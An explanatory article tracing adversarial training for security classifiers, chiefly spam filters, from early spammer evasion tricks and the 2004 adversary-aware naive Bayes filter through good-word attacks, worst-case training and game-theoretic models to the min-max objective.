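# Adversarial training in security classification: its origins and its use against adversaries who adapt

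## Security classifiers and the adversaries who respond to them

Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier harder to fool. The developer alters inputs so that the classifier gets them wrong, labels them correctly, and trains the classifier on them along with ordinary inputs. The method got its current name from work on image recognition around 2014. Spam filter developers had faced the same problem years earlier, and a version of the method dates from 2004.

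A security classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to separate malicious items, such as spam, malware or fraudulent payments, from benign ones. When it works, it costs attackers money, unlike a program that sorts flowers or handwritten digits. A spammer whose messages are blocked therefore has a strong reason to rewrite them until they get through.

### Features, scores and errors

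The program first reduces each item to features, which are measurable properties such as the presence of a word in an email or a permission that an app requests. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, each feature has a weight, and the program adds up the weights of the features it finds:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For a spam filter, xᵢ is 1 if the i-th word of the vocabulary occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. A word with a positive weight raises the total, and a word with a negative weight lowers it. The filter labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Training searches for the weights that give the least error on a set of messages with known labels.

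The "Bayesian" filters that spread in 2002 and 2003 are mathematically much the same, though they look different. They estimate, for each word, the probability that a message containing it is spam, and then combine these probabilities as if the words were independent. On a logarithmic scale, the combination is a sum of weights. In *So Far, So Good*, Paul Graham (2003) reported that his own filter gave the word "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848, which corresponds to a weight of about +4.2.

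A false positive is a benign item that the classifier labels malicious, and a false negative is a malicious item that it labels benign. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* explains why false positives are worse in email. A false negative briefly irritates the user, but a false positive can make an important message disappear without the user knowing, if the server deletes the mail it flags. Even a filter that only moves spam to a folder is much less useful once users have to search that folder for missing mail.

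Nobody could say exactly how much worse a false positive is than a missed spam. Fawcett lists the workarounds used at the time: Graham counted every word from legitimate mail twice, another group labelled a message spam only at a probability of .999, and a third tried cost ratios of 1, 10 and 100. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports a test on Graham-Cumming's own mail, in which his filter caught 99.80% of 3,417 spam messages and wrongly blocked 0.06% of 6,658 legitimate ones. The filter therefore let through about seven spam messages and blocked about four legitimate ones, and whether that is a good result depends on what those four messages were.

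Malware detectors face the same asymmetry on a larger scale. Nearly all the files on an ordinary computer are benign, so a false positive rate of 0.1% over 100,000 of them produces 100 false alarms, any of which may disable a program that someone needs. False alarms can also help an attacker directly. Intrusion detection systems watch network traffic for attacks, and *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes an adversary who provokes so many errors in one that its administrators switch it off.

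A classifier's clean performance includes both of its error rates, measured on items that nobody has altered to fool it. A defence that stops every attack but blocks a tenth of legitimate mail is useless.

### Why deployment breaks the usual assumption

Learning weights from old messages makes sense only if new messages resemble them. The usual assumption, called stationarity, is that future items will follow the same distribution as the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) calls violations of this assumption the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms.

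Some of the change in spam would happen even if filters did not exist. Fawcett cites one user's count over a month in which spam made up between 32% and 90% of each day's mail. Spam topics also change. In April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", but the campaign soon died down, and few of the words specific to it remained useful for prediction. This change over time in the items a classifier receives is called drift, and a filter that retrains on recent mail can follow much of it.

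Other drift is caused by the filter itself. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the data miner's actions don't affect the data, which is false in spam, intrusion and fraud detection. The playing-card sellers changed the vocabulary of spam by accident, but a spammer who studies the filter changes it where the filter is weak. Average accuracy on last month's mail is therefore little guide to how well the filter will catch that spammer's messages.

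A linear filter that labels messages scoring above 0 as spam might give a mortgage advertisement a score of +3.0. The spammer knows of three innocuous words, say "seminar", "grandma" and "invoice", each with a weight of -1.2. Adding one lowers the score to +1.8 and adding two lowers it to +0.6, so the filter still labels the message spam. With all three, the score is 3.0 - 3.6 = -0.6, and the filter delivers the message with its offer and link unchanged.

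This is an evasion attack because the spammer changed a malicious item after training so that the filter labelled it benign. The altered message is an adversarial example. The spammer only had to add three words, which can be printed in white on a white background where the reader will not notice them. Removing "refinance" and "mortgage" would also lower the score, but it would weaken the sales pitch. A defender therefore has to choose an attack model, an assumption about which changes the adversary can make, what the adversary loses by making them, and what the adversary knows.

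The example also shows that trying to avoid false positives can make a filter easier to evade. If the filter's owner raises the threshold to +1.0 to spare legitimate mail, adding two words is enough to get spam past the filter.

In adversarial training, developers would label the altered advertisement as spam and retrain the filter with it. Suppose the weight of each of the three words moves from -1.2 to -0.3. The same message now scores +2.1, and the filter catches it. However, those words now lower the scores of legitimate messages by less, so false positives may rise. The spammer can also look for three other words, so developers usually generate new attacks against each retrained version.

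### The early contest over spam

According to Fawcett, early spam had subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and simple rules on message headers caught it. When filters began to scan the body of the message for words such as "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or broke up the word with invisible HTML comments. Filter writers then stripped out the stray punctuation and bogus tags before scanning, and counted them as further evidence of spam.

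Disguising a word could make spam easier for a learning filter to catch. In Graham's filter, "V1agra" had a spam probability of .9998, a weight of about +8.5, which was twice the weight of "Viagra". Legitimate correspondents do not write "V1agra", so the disguise worked only for the first few spammers who used it. Graham saw only two ways to get past a Bayesian filter, which were to use fewer bad words or more good ones. Adding random dictionary words mostly had no net effect, since a word picked at random is about as likely to occur in spam as in real mail.

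Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004, and found that four in five still contained some trick to confuse filters. HTML comments were in decline, while invisible text filled with innocent words remained popular. The share of spam with no tricks was rising, and he suggested that some spammers had realised the tricks made their messages easier to spot. He advised buyers to insist on a filter that its vendor updated at least daily. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recount how spammers put their text into images from 2005, defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added visual noise to defeat it.

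John Graham-Cumming went further in January 2004, when he described a systematic attack on a learned filter in a talk at an MIT spam conference on how to beat an adaptive spam filter. He had tried two methods on POPFile, an open-source Bayesian filter he had written. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the modified messages got through, much as Graham would have predicted.

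The second method used feedback from delivered messages. Each message contained random words and a web bug, a reference to a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches when it displays the message. When the image was fetched, the sender knew the message had arrived. Graham-Cumming used these reports to train a second Bayesian filter to identify the words associated with successful delivery. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter.

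Graham had argued in December 2002 that spammers could not find out which words would best protect a message from a filter, because these are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms of the recipient's work, which differ for every recipient. The talk showed that spammers could find them, though only with a lot of effort per victim. A few weeks later, someone on a programmers' mailing list proposed an easier method, collecting words from web pages on which the victim's address appears. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tested this and found it less effective than the feedback method, but that about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address were purely "ham", the filter writers' term for legitimate mail.

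The experiment is weak evidence about real spam. It covered one recipient and one filter, Graham-Cumming himself called the feedback attack impractical, and the attack fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images. Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu got spam past the filter SpamBayes without any feedback by adding 50 common English words, but the same trick failed against another filter, CRM-114. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to Wittel and Wu's test messages because they had hardly any of the header information that most Bayesian filters rely on. The method of his own experiment had a lasting influence, and Huang and colleagues credit the talk with first suggesting the study of attacks that add or change words.

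### What the adversary knows, and what the adversary can touch

The spammer in the worked example could look up the weights, which makes it a white-box attack. In such an attack, the attacker knows the classifier's inner workings, which for Biggio and Roli means the training data, features, learning algorithm and learned weights. Graham-Cumming's feedback attack was closer to the black-box case, in which the attacker can only observe the classifier's answers. Biggio and Roli add that no attacker is wholly ignorant. Anyone who attacks a spam filter knows that it examines words, and padding a program with code that never runs achieves nothing against a detector that monitors how programs behave. Biggio and Roli would call the second Bayesian filter in Graham-Cumming's experiment a surrogate, a stand-in that the attacker trains and studies in place of the real target.

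The protection a classifier gets from secrecy depends on how much the attacker knows. According to Barreno and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary separates the two labels may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that attackers know the algorithm, as cryptographers do with ciphers. They think it more reasonable to count on some secrecy for the training data, and warn that assuming the attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic.

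The adversary may also be able to influence the training data. Barreno and colleagues made this the first axis of their taxonomy. Causative attacks alter the training process by influencing the data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and look for mistakes the classifier already makes. These are now more commonly called data poisoning and evasion. The second axis is the type of damage. Integrity attacks get malicious items through as false negatives, and availability attacks cause so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes unusable. The third axis is how specific the attack is, ranging from targeted attacks, such as those on one particular message, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any error will do. Huang and colleagues kept this scheme in 2011 and added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier.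 Adding three innocent words to an advertisement is an exploratory integrity attack. According to Huang and colleagues, so are most of the attacks that spammers have used.

Graham-Cumming also tried poisoning a filter that retrained itself on every message, treating its own label as correct. He fed it spam messages that each consisted of a single random eight-letter word under a real spam header. Each message added to the filter's count of known spam, which lowered the estimated probability of every genuine spam word. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.80% to under 97%. The attack took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered. Discarding rare words from the database or ending the automatic retraining would have stopped it.

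Adversarial training addresses evasion and assumes that the training labels are correct, whereas defences against poisoning assume that the training data may have been corrupted. The two problems still overlap in practice, because a filter that learns from new mail to keep up with evasion lets the adversary influence what it learns. Huang and colleagues therefore describe retraining as both an effective defence and something an attacker can exploit to amplify a weak attack over many rounds.

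In 2004, people mostly updated classifiers by hand to keep up with adversaries. Domingos described the only available remedy as rebuilding the classifier ad hoc each time an adversary got through. He and his colleagues proposed treating the contest as a game instead, in which the filter would compute the spammer's best reply before the spammer made it.

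## The 2004 spam filter that anticipated the spammer

Domingos and four colleagues at the University of Washington presented their filter in August 2004. Later papers usually cite the work as Dalvi et al., after its first author, Nilesh Dalvi. The filter is based on naive Bayes, the method behind the "Bayesian" filters then in common use. The researchers worked out how a spammer would disguise each spam message to get past such a filter. They then changed the filter's calculation so that a message counts as suspicious if it looks like spam disguised in this way.

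### What each side gains and loses

The model is a game with two players, the filter and the spammer. A message x has the true label + if it is spam and − if it is legitimate. The spammer can replace a spam message x with an altered version A(x), but cannot touch legitimate mail. The filter receives A(x) and gives it a label, C(A(x)). Each side tries to maximise its average payoff:

U_C = Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features used]

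U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here y is the true label, and W(x, A(x)) is what the spammer pays to turn x into A(x), the sum of the costs of the individual changes. Measuring a word costs a spam filter almost nothing, so the experiments left that term untested. It would matter more in counter-terrorism, where collecting one feature can take many staff and expensive equipment. The payoffs in the experiments were:

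| Outcome | Filter | Spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | +1 | 0 |
| Spam delivered | −1 | +20 |
| Legitimate message delivered | +1 | 0 |
| Legitimate message blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

Delivering a message is worth 20 to the spammer. If each added word costs 1 and a disguise would take more than 20 words, the disguise costs more than the delivery is worth, so the spammer sends the message unchanged.

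Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. The researchers state that one always exists in a simplified game where each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. In general, though, finding an equilibrium is intractable, because a strategy for the filter assigns a label to every possible message. Ten words that can each be present or absent make 1,024 possible messages, and so 2^1,024 possible filters. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which the researchers thought highly unrealistic.

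They settled for a sequence of moves that looks more like what happens in practice. They first train the filter as if nobody will interfere, then find the spammer's best disguise against it, and finally compute the filter's best response to that disguise. Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, call this scheme "forward myopic". Each side responds to the other's last move without planning further ahead.

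### The spammer's cheapest disguise

Naive Bayes scores a message by its log-odds, the logarithm of how much more likely it is to be spam than legitimate:

log [P(+|x) / P(−|x)] = log [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|+) / P(xᵢ|−)]

Each term in the sum is the weight of one feature. The filter blocks the message if blocking has the higher expected payoff, which is the case when

P(+|x) / P(−|x) > [U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)] / [U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)]

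where the first sign in each bracket is the label given and the second is the true one. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the right-hand side is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter blocks a message if it is at least 85% likely to be spam. A penalty of 100 raises this to 98%, and a penalty of 1,000 to 99.8%.

A message's gap is the distance from its score down to the threshold. The spammer must find the set of changes with the lowest total cost that lowers the score by at least the gap. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs items of different weights and values, and solving it exactly can take a very long time. Domingos and his colleagues rounded the scores to whole units so they could build the solution step by step in a reasonable time. They called the result the minimum cost camouflage.

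A small invented example shows the calculation. Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that the filter looks for only four words:

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Effect of adding it on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 50% | 5% | +2.94 |
| linguistics | 10% | 50% | −2.20 |
| talk | 25% | 50% | −1.10 |
| lab | 25% | 50% | −1.10 |

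A spammer has a message that contains "mortgage" and none of the other three words. Its probability among spam is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.253, and among legitimate mail it is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00625. The odds are therefore 40.5 to 1, and the score is the logarithm of 40.5, or 3.70. The threshold is the logarithm of 5.5, or 1.70, so the score is 2.00 above it.

Adding "linguistics" closes the gap, and so does adding both "talk" and "lab". If each word costs 1, the spammer adds "linguistics". If each letter costs 0.1 instead, the spammer adds "talk" and "lab", which together cost 0.7, while "linguistics" costs 1.1. The best choice of words therefore depends on the spammer's costs as well as the filter's weights.

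### The filter's reply

Only one quantity in the filter's calculation changes when a spammer interferes. Legitimate mail arrives as before, and the share of spam stays the same. But the probability of receiving a particular message x′ from a spammer now has to include every spam message that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), over all x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have left it unchanged, either because it already gets past naive Bayes or because no disguise would be worth making.

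In the example, suppose each added word costs the spammer 1 and a message arrives with "mortgage" and "linguistics". Naive Bayes gives odds of 4.5 to 1 that it is spam and delivers it. The aware filter adds the probability that a spammer wrote the message that way (0.028) to the probability that the spammer started with "mortgage" alone and added "linguistics" (0.253). The total, 0.281, is ten times the first probability, so the odds rise to 45 to 1 and the filter blocks the message.

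The aware filter delivers a message that contains only "mortgage", which naive Bayes would have blocked. A spammer who started with that message would have added "linguistics", so the probability that spam arrives in this form is zero.

With a real vocabulary, checking every possible original would take far too long, and much of the paper is about avoiding that search. A spammer who wants to minimize effort makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one of them must cause the message to be classified as spam again. The researchers also proved that if x′ is the disguise requiring the least effort for some message, it is also the one requiring the least effort for any version of that message with only some of the changes made. The filter can therefore find every change that could be part of a disguise by testing the words of x′ one at a time. Counting only the originals that differ from x′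 in one word gives a lower bound on the sum, and this bound worked well in the experiments. The filter took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

In the paper's pseudocode, the expected payoff of blocking a message should include U_C(+,−), the penalty for blocking legitimate mail, but the printed line mistakenly has U_C(−,+).

### Results on Ling-Spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The researchers tried three attacks, in which the spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 letters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Each cell below gives the number of spam messages missed, followed by the number of legitimate messages blocked.

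| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, words added | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Aware filter, words added | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, letters limited | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Aware filter, letters limited | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
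| Aware filter, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes. The filter that anticipated this attack missed only 93 messages, about the same as the 94 that naive Bayes missed with no attack. It hardly improved on that number because the spammer has no reason to change spam that naive Bayes already misses, so those messages contain no trace of an attack.

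Replacing words with synonyms was a weaker attack because few words have many synonyms, but the aware filter recovered less of the loss. It still missed 164 messages, 70 more than naive Bayes missed without an attack. Domingos and his colleagues don't explain the difference.

The fall from two false positives to none is too small to be strong evidence about the error rate, but it has a large effect on the payoffs. With a penalty of 1,000, the counts imply an average payoff of 0.54 per message for naive Bayes without an attack and 0.89 for the aware filter under attack, and nearly all of that difference comes from a single legitimate message.

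The example above, however, gives a reason to expect fewer false positives. The spammer rarely sends a message that naive Bayes would block, so such a message is probably legitimate. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in their own version of the filter and gave the same explanation in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*.

Their results also suggest that Ling-Spam is an easy case, perhaps because its legitimate mail is all about one subject. In their tests, spammers who could add at most two words got all their spam past naive Bayes on both Ling-Spam and Enron-Spam, a collection of business email. Against these spammers, the aware filter missed 5.7% of the spam and blocked 3.9% of the legitimate mail on Ling-Spam, but missed 30.5% and blocked 13.2% on Enron-Spam. That is much better than naive Bayes, which caught no spam, but few people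 would accept losing one in eight of their legitimate messages.

Domingos and his colleagues also used a second collection, with 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs. More than half of it was spam, so the attacks did more damage, and the average payoff of naive Bayes fell below zero. The aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. It did only slightly worse on this collection when trained on Ling-Spam instead, which the researchers took as a sign that it could cope with ordinary drift.

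### The repeated game

So far each side has reacted to the other only once, but the researchers also ran the contest for many rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words. The aware filter's score is no longer a simple sum of weights, so the spammer's calculation doesn't apply to it directly. The researchers therefore had the spammer train a new naive Bayes model on the aware filter's decisions and attack that model instead, much as Graham-Cumming had trained a second filter on reports of delivery.

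In each round, the spammer started again from the original test messages and disguised them to get past the latest naive Bayes model. The aware filter, built on the same model, labelled the disguised messages. A new naive Bayes model then learned from the labelled messages, and both sides used it in the next round. The new model performed about as well as the aware filter, so the spammer was not attacking a much weaker target.

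The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, and by the widest margin when the penalty was 1,000. But the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

The spammer's choice of words caused this. Suppose the spammer adds "linguistics" in one round. Much of that round's spam contains the word, so the next model no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer switches to "talk" and "lab". "Linguistics" becomes rare in spam again, the following model again treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammer returns to it. Each model learned only from the latest round of mail. A model trained on the earlier rounds as well would probably have learned to discount both sets of words, but Domingos and his colleagues did not try this.

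### How far the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that each side knows everything about the other, including the filter's weights and the spammer's costs. Domingos and his colleagues admitted that this is unlikely in practice, but thought that each side could usually make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied how an attacker could learn enough to evade it.

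The filter can fail if it is designed around a wrong guess about what the spammer is trying to minimize. In the four-word example, it is designed for a spammer who adds as few words as possible and, if either of two single words would do, picks the one with the larger effect. It therefore checks for "linguistics". A spammer who instead adds as few letters as possible sends "mortgage", "talk" and "lab". The filter does not connect this message with the original, which contained only "mortgage", so the message's odds stay at 4.5 to 1 and it gets through.

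Naveiro and colleagues measured the effect of a related mistake, misjudging the spammer's beliefs, on 4,601 emails with a spammer who could add one word. They varied how likely the spammer thought the filter was to block each message. One version of the filter assumed a single fixed value for those beliefs, while their own used a range. It simulated 1,000 spammers with different gains, costs and beliefs, and weighted each possible original message by the share of them who would have turned it into the message received. The two versions were about equally accurate when the real spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed value. As those beliefs moved away from it, the fixed version lost accuracy, while the other stayed above 87%. However, allowing for too much uncertainty made the filter less accurate against a spammer who behaved as expected.

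The derivation also assumes that the spammer believes the filter to be plain naive Bayes. Under the formula, a spam message that naive Bayes would block and that the spammer would find worth disguising never arrives undisguised. A spammer who knew the filter was different could therefore get such messages through by sending them unchanged. On Ling-Spam, with a penalty of 10, naive Bayes caught 387 unaltered spam messages, all of which the spammer would have found worth disguising. If the spammer had sent those 387 unchanged, the aware filter should have delivered every one. The published results for the aware filter don't show this weakness because they cover only mail that the spammer had attacked. The repeated game doesn't show it either, because the spammer in it keeps attacking a naive Bayes model.

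The problem in the example disappears if the filter assigns a one-in-five chance to the spammer sending "mortgage" undisguised. The odds for that message then become 8.1 to 1, and the filter blocks it. The odds for the message with "linguistics" are still about 37 to 1. The weakness therefore comes from predicting the spammer's move with certainty, not from summing over possible originals.

The approach still needs some model of the attacker. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a program that sorts files into trojans, adware, viruses and benign software from 76 yes-or-no features. Changing one feature per malicious file cut the program's accuracy from 68% to 52%. Modelling the attacker's choices brought it back to 66%. Assuming instead that every file one change away was equally likely to be the original left accuracy at 52%.

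Finally, the method assumes that the training data are untampered, because it uses them to estimate how spammers write before they start disguising their messages. The assumption is reasonable for the first filter spammers face. But a filter that has been in use for a year has mostly collected spam already altered to get past it, so the sum over originals would apply the disguise twice. Data poisoning also breaks the assumption. Biggio and Roli cite an attack by Nelson and colleagues, who sent spam full of innocent words so that a filter would learn to block legitimate mail.

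### Why this was not yet adversarial training

In the 2004 paper's main method, the aware filter takes its word counts from the original training messages, with no generated attacks added. It uses its attack model only when a message arrives, to work out what the message might have been before a spammer changed it. This does not match the account by Biggio and Roli, who say the filter's designers repeatedly retrained it on simulated attacks and compare it to adversarial training.

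Adversarial training adds the disguised spam to the training data, and the retrained filter scores each new message as it stands. The last column below shows the effect on the four-word example. It gives the odds after one round of this training, in which naive Bayes learns from every spam message and its disguised copy in equal parts.

| Message | Naive Bayes | Aware filter | Naive Bayes trained on disguised spam |
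|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 40.5, blocked | 0, delivered | 31.0, blocked |
| mortgage, linguistics | 4.5, delivered | 45, blocked | 14.0, blocked |
| mortgage, talk, lab | 4.5, delivered | 4.5, delivered | 3.4, delivered |

The retrained filter blocks both the disguised message and the original because it was trained on both and does not rely on the spammer always using the disguise. The tradeoff is more false positives, with 2.5% of legitimate mail blocked in the example, compared with 1.9% for each of the other two filters. Neither method stops a disguise that its designer did not foresee.

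The repeated game came closer to adversarial training because a new naive Bayes model learned from disguised mail in every round. But the labels on that mail came from the aware filter and included its mistakes, whereas adversarial training uses the correct labels. The researchers introduced the new models to give the spammer a simple target, and the aware filter still worked backwards from each message it received.

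Working backwards also takes a lot of computation. If a spammer may add any words, the number of possible originals doubles with each word in the message that the spammer could have added. Gallego and colleagues found their backward method infeasible for images and other inputs with very many features. They point out that simulating what an attacker would do to a known message is easier than inferring the original from an altered one. For large problems, they therefore moved the simulation into training, so that the developer does this computation before the classifier goes into use.

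## How training on attacks became a general method, 2005 to 2017

Researchers trained spam filters on simulated attacks as early as 2005, before Gallego and colleagues moved simulated attacks into training in 2020. By 2017, work on spam, malware and images had turned this into a general method for any classifier that a developer can compute a good attack against.

### Good words and retraining

The spammer in the 2004 model knew every weight in the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked what a spammer could do by only sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one delivered message, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time, sending each version. When the filter stops blocking the message, the feature that changed last must have a nonzero weight. If the features are continuous, the attacker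 can then work out the relative weights of all the others by similar searches. The evasion with the lowest penalty for the attacker changes a single feature, the one with the most weight per unit of penalty.

Words are harder because they are either present or absent. Even determining whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know this. He starts with a delivered message that differs from his ideal message in many words, and repeatedly undoes any unnecessary change or replaces two changes with one. Lowd and Meek prove that when neither step works any more, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get past the filter.

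For a spammer sending millions of messages, a reusable list of words is more practical than a separate search for each message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how long such a list must be. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but maximum entropy chooses them directly to separate the two labels. Both blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attributed partly to users' labelling errors. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

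| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public texts with public spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps the first good ones | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests words and keeps the best ones | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, so a buyer who tested only on such mail would have chosen it. But it did much worse than naive Bayes against a spammer who could test words, because it had given some words very large negative weights.

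Lowd and Meek then tried retraining the filters on attack messages. They took 5,000 recent messages and added random words from a list of 1,000 good ones to each spam message until it got through, giving up after 100 words. They added these messages, correctly labelled, to the original training data. Before retraining, attacks on another 5,000 messages cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, the filters under attack blocked between 0.15% less and 1.38% more spam than the original filters had blocked without an attack.

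This was effectively adversarial training, though only one round of it. The result somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining. The 5,000 new messages would have had little effect among 500,000 old ones, so Lowd and Meek duplicated them, choosing the number of copies by its results on test data. More importantly, the spammer used the same word list before and after retraining. Lowd and Meek say that they assume, "and hope", that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this, since the quicker search usually found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages.

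Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006) reached the same remedy in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, using a much larger collection of about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones. Their filters were very accurate until the researchers attacked them, and retraining taught the filters to identify the attack messages.

### Training against the worst case

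A filter retrained on one word list may not handle others. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a classifier to withstand the loss of any K or fewer features, without generating any attacks.

Their starting point was the hinge loss, the measure of error that a support vector machine (SVM) minimizes in training. For an item with features x and correct label y, where y is +1 or −1, the loss is

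max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. It is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. An adversary who can set K features to zero will pick the K that contribute most to the correct answer. If s is the sum of those K contributions, the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

Suppose a filter gives the four words in a spam message weights of +2.0, +1.5, +0.5 and −1.0. The score is 3.0 and the loss is zero. With K = 2, the adversary deletes the first two words, the score falls to −0.5, and the loss is 1.5. Another filter might give the same words weights of +1.0, +1.0, +1.0 and 0. It also scores the message at 3.0, but after the two worst deletions the score is 1.0 and the loss is still zero. Training on the worst-case loss therefore favours the second filter, which spreads its evidence over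 more words.

Globerson and Roweis showed that a standard optimization program can find the best weights exactly. The program needed a variable for every feature of every training example, so it was practical only up to about a thousand features and a thousand examples. Their tests used only 50 training emails. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, their method made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even when no features were deleted. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, it did better than the SVM until about 20 of the 185 terms were deleted, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common label.

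These tests deleted features at random, so they are better evidence about missing data than about spammers. The attack model is also an odd fit for spam, because it allows deletions from legitimate mail, which a spammer cannot change, and leaves out added words, which Lowd and Meek had just shown to be a very effective attack.

In 2007, Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, replaced deletion with any set of changes that should not alter the correct label. The developer only has to supply a procedure that finds the worst change for a given item and classifier. Their main algorithm works like this:

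1. Start with an untrained classifier and an empty list of altered examples.
2. For each training example, find the allowed change that the current classifier handles worst.
3. If that change is worse than those already on the list by more than a small tolerance, add it and refit the classifier.
4. Stop when a full pass through the data adds nothing.

RAD, a later retraining algorithm for security classifiers, also alternates between attacking the classifier and refitting it. Teo and colleagues could prove that their algorithm converges because their loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

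They also compared the worst-case method with the older practice of adding every altered copy to the training data in advance. For handwritten digits, they allowed 20 changes, such as small shifts and rotations. Both methods were clearly more accurate than training without altered digits, but the worst-case method produced a classifier that had to store only about half as many examples.

For spam, the adversary could multiply the counts of up to ten words by anything from 0.5 to 8. Accuracy on 7,500 test emails rose from 74.75% with the ordinary loss to 81.73% with worst-case deletions and 83.71% with worst-case scaling. Nobody had altered these emails to fool the classifiers, so the gain is in accuracy on ordinary mail, perhaps because the test mail differed from the training mail. Multiplying a count of zero gives zero, so this adversary still cannot add a good word that the message did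 not contain.

### Who moves first

Worst-case training assumes an adversary who wants only to make the classifier fail. But a spammer wants sales, so a disguise that ruins the sales pitch is worthless. Two groups returned to game theory to account for the adversary's own interests. Both used a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. One group had the defender move first, and the other had the adversary move first.

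Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, modeled the problem as a game in which the adversary moves first. Their example is a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails a day, a sign that malware is using it to send spam. The attacker can avoid the alarm by sending fewer emails, but earns very little if it sends almost none. The defender can lower the threshold, but eventually the detector flags too many innocent machines. The game reaches equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues proposed computing this equilibrium before deployment, to find out whether the detector would still be worth using once attackers had adapted to it.

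In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), Brückner and Scheffer modeled adversarial prediction as a game in which the learner moves first. For example, an email provider deploys a filter, and spammers then write their messages with that filter in mind. The learner therefore has to choose the weights that will perform best after the spammer's best response, which nests one optimization problem inside another. The model assumes that the spammer knows the filter completely, which is usually too pessimistic because email providers do not publish their filters.

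If the adversary's gain equals the learner's loss, the inner problem is to find the change that increases that loss the most, and the game becomes worst-case training.

### The min-max objective

The result is the objective that researchers now associate with adversarial training:

min over w of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ in Δ of ℓ(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ]

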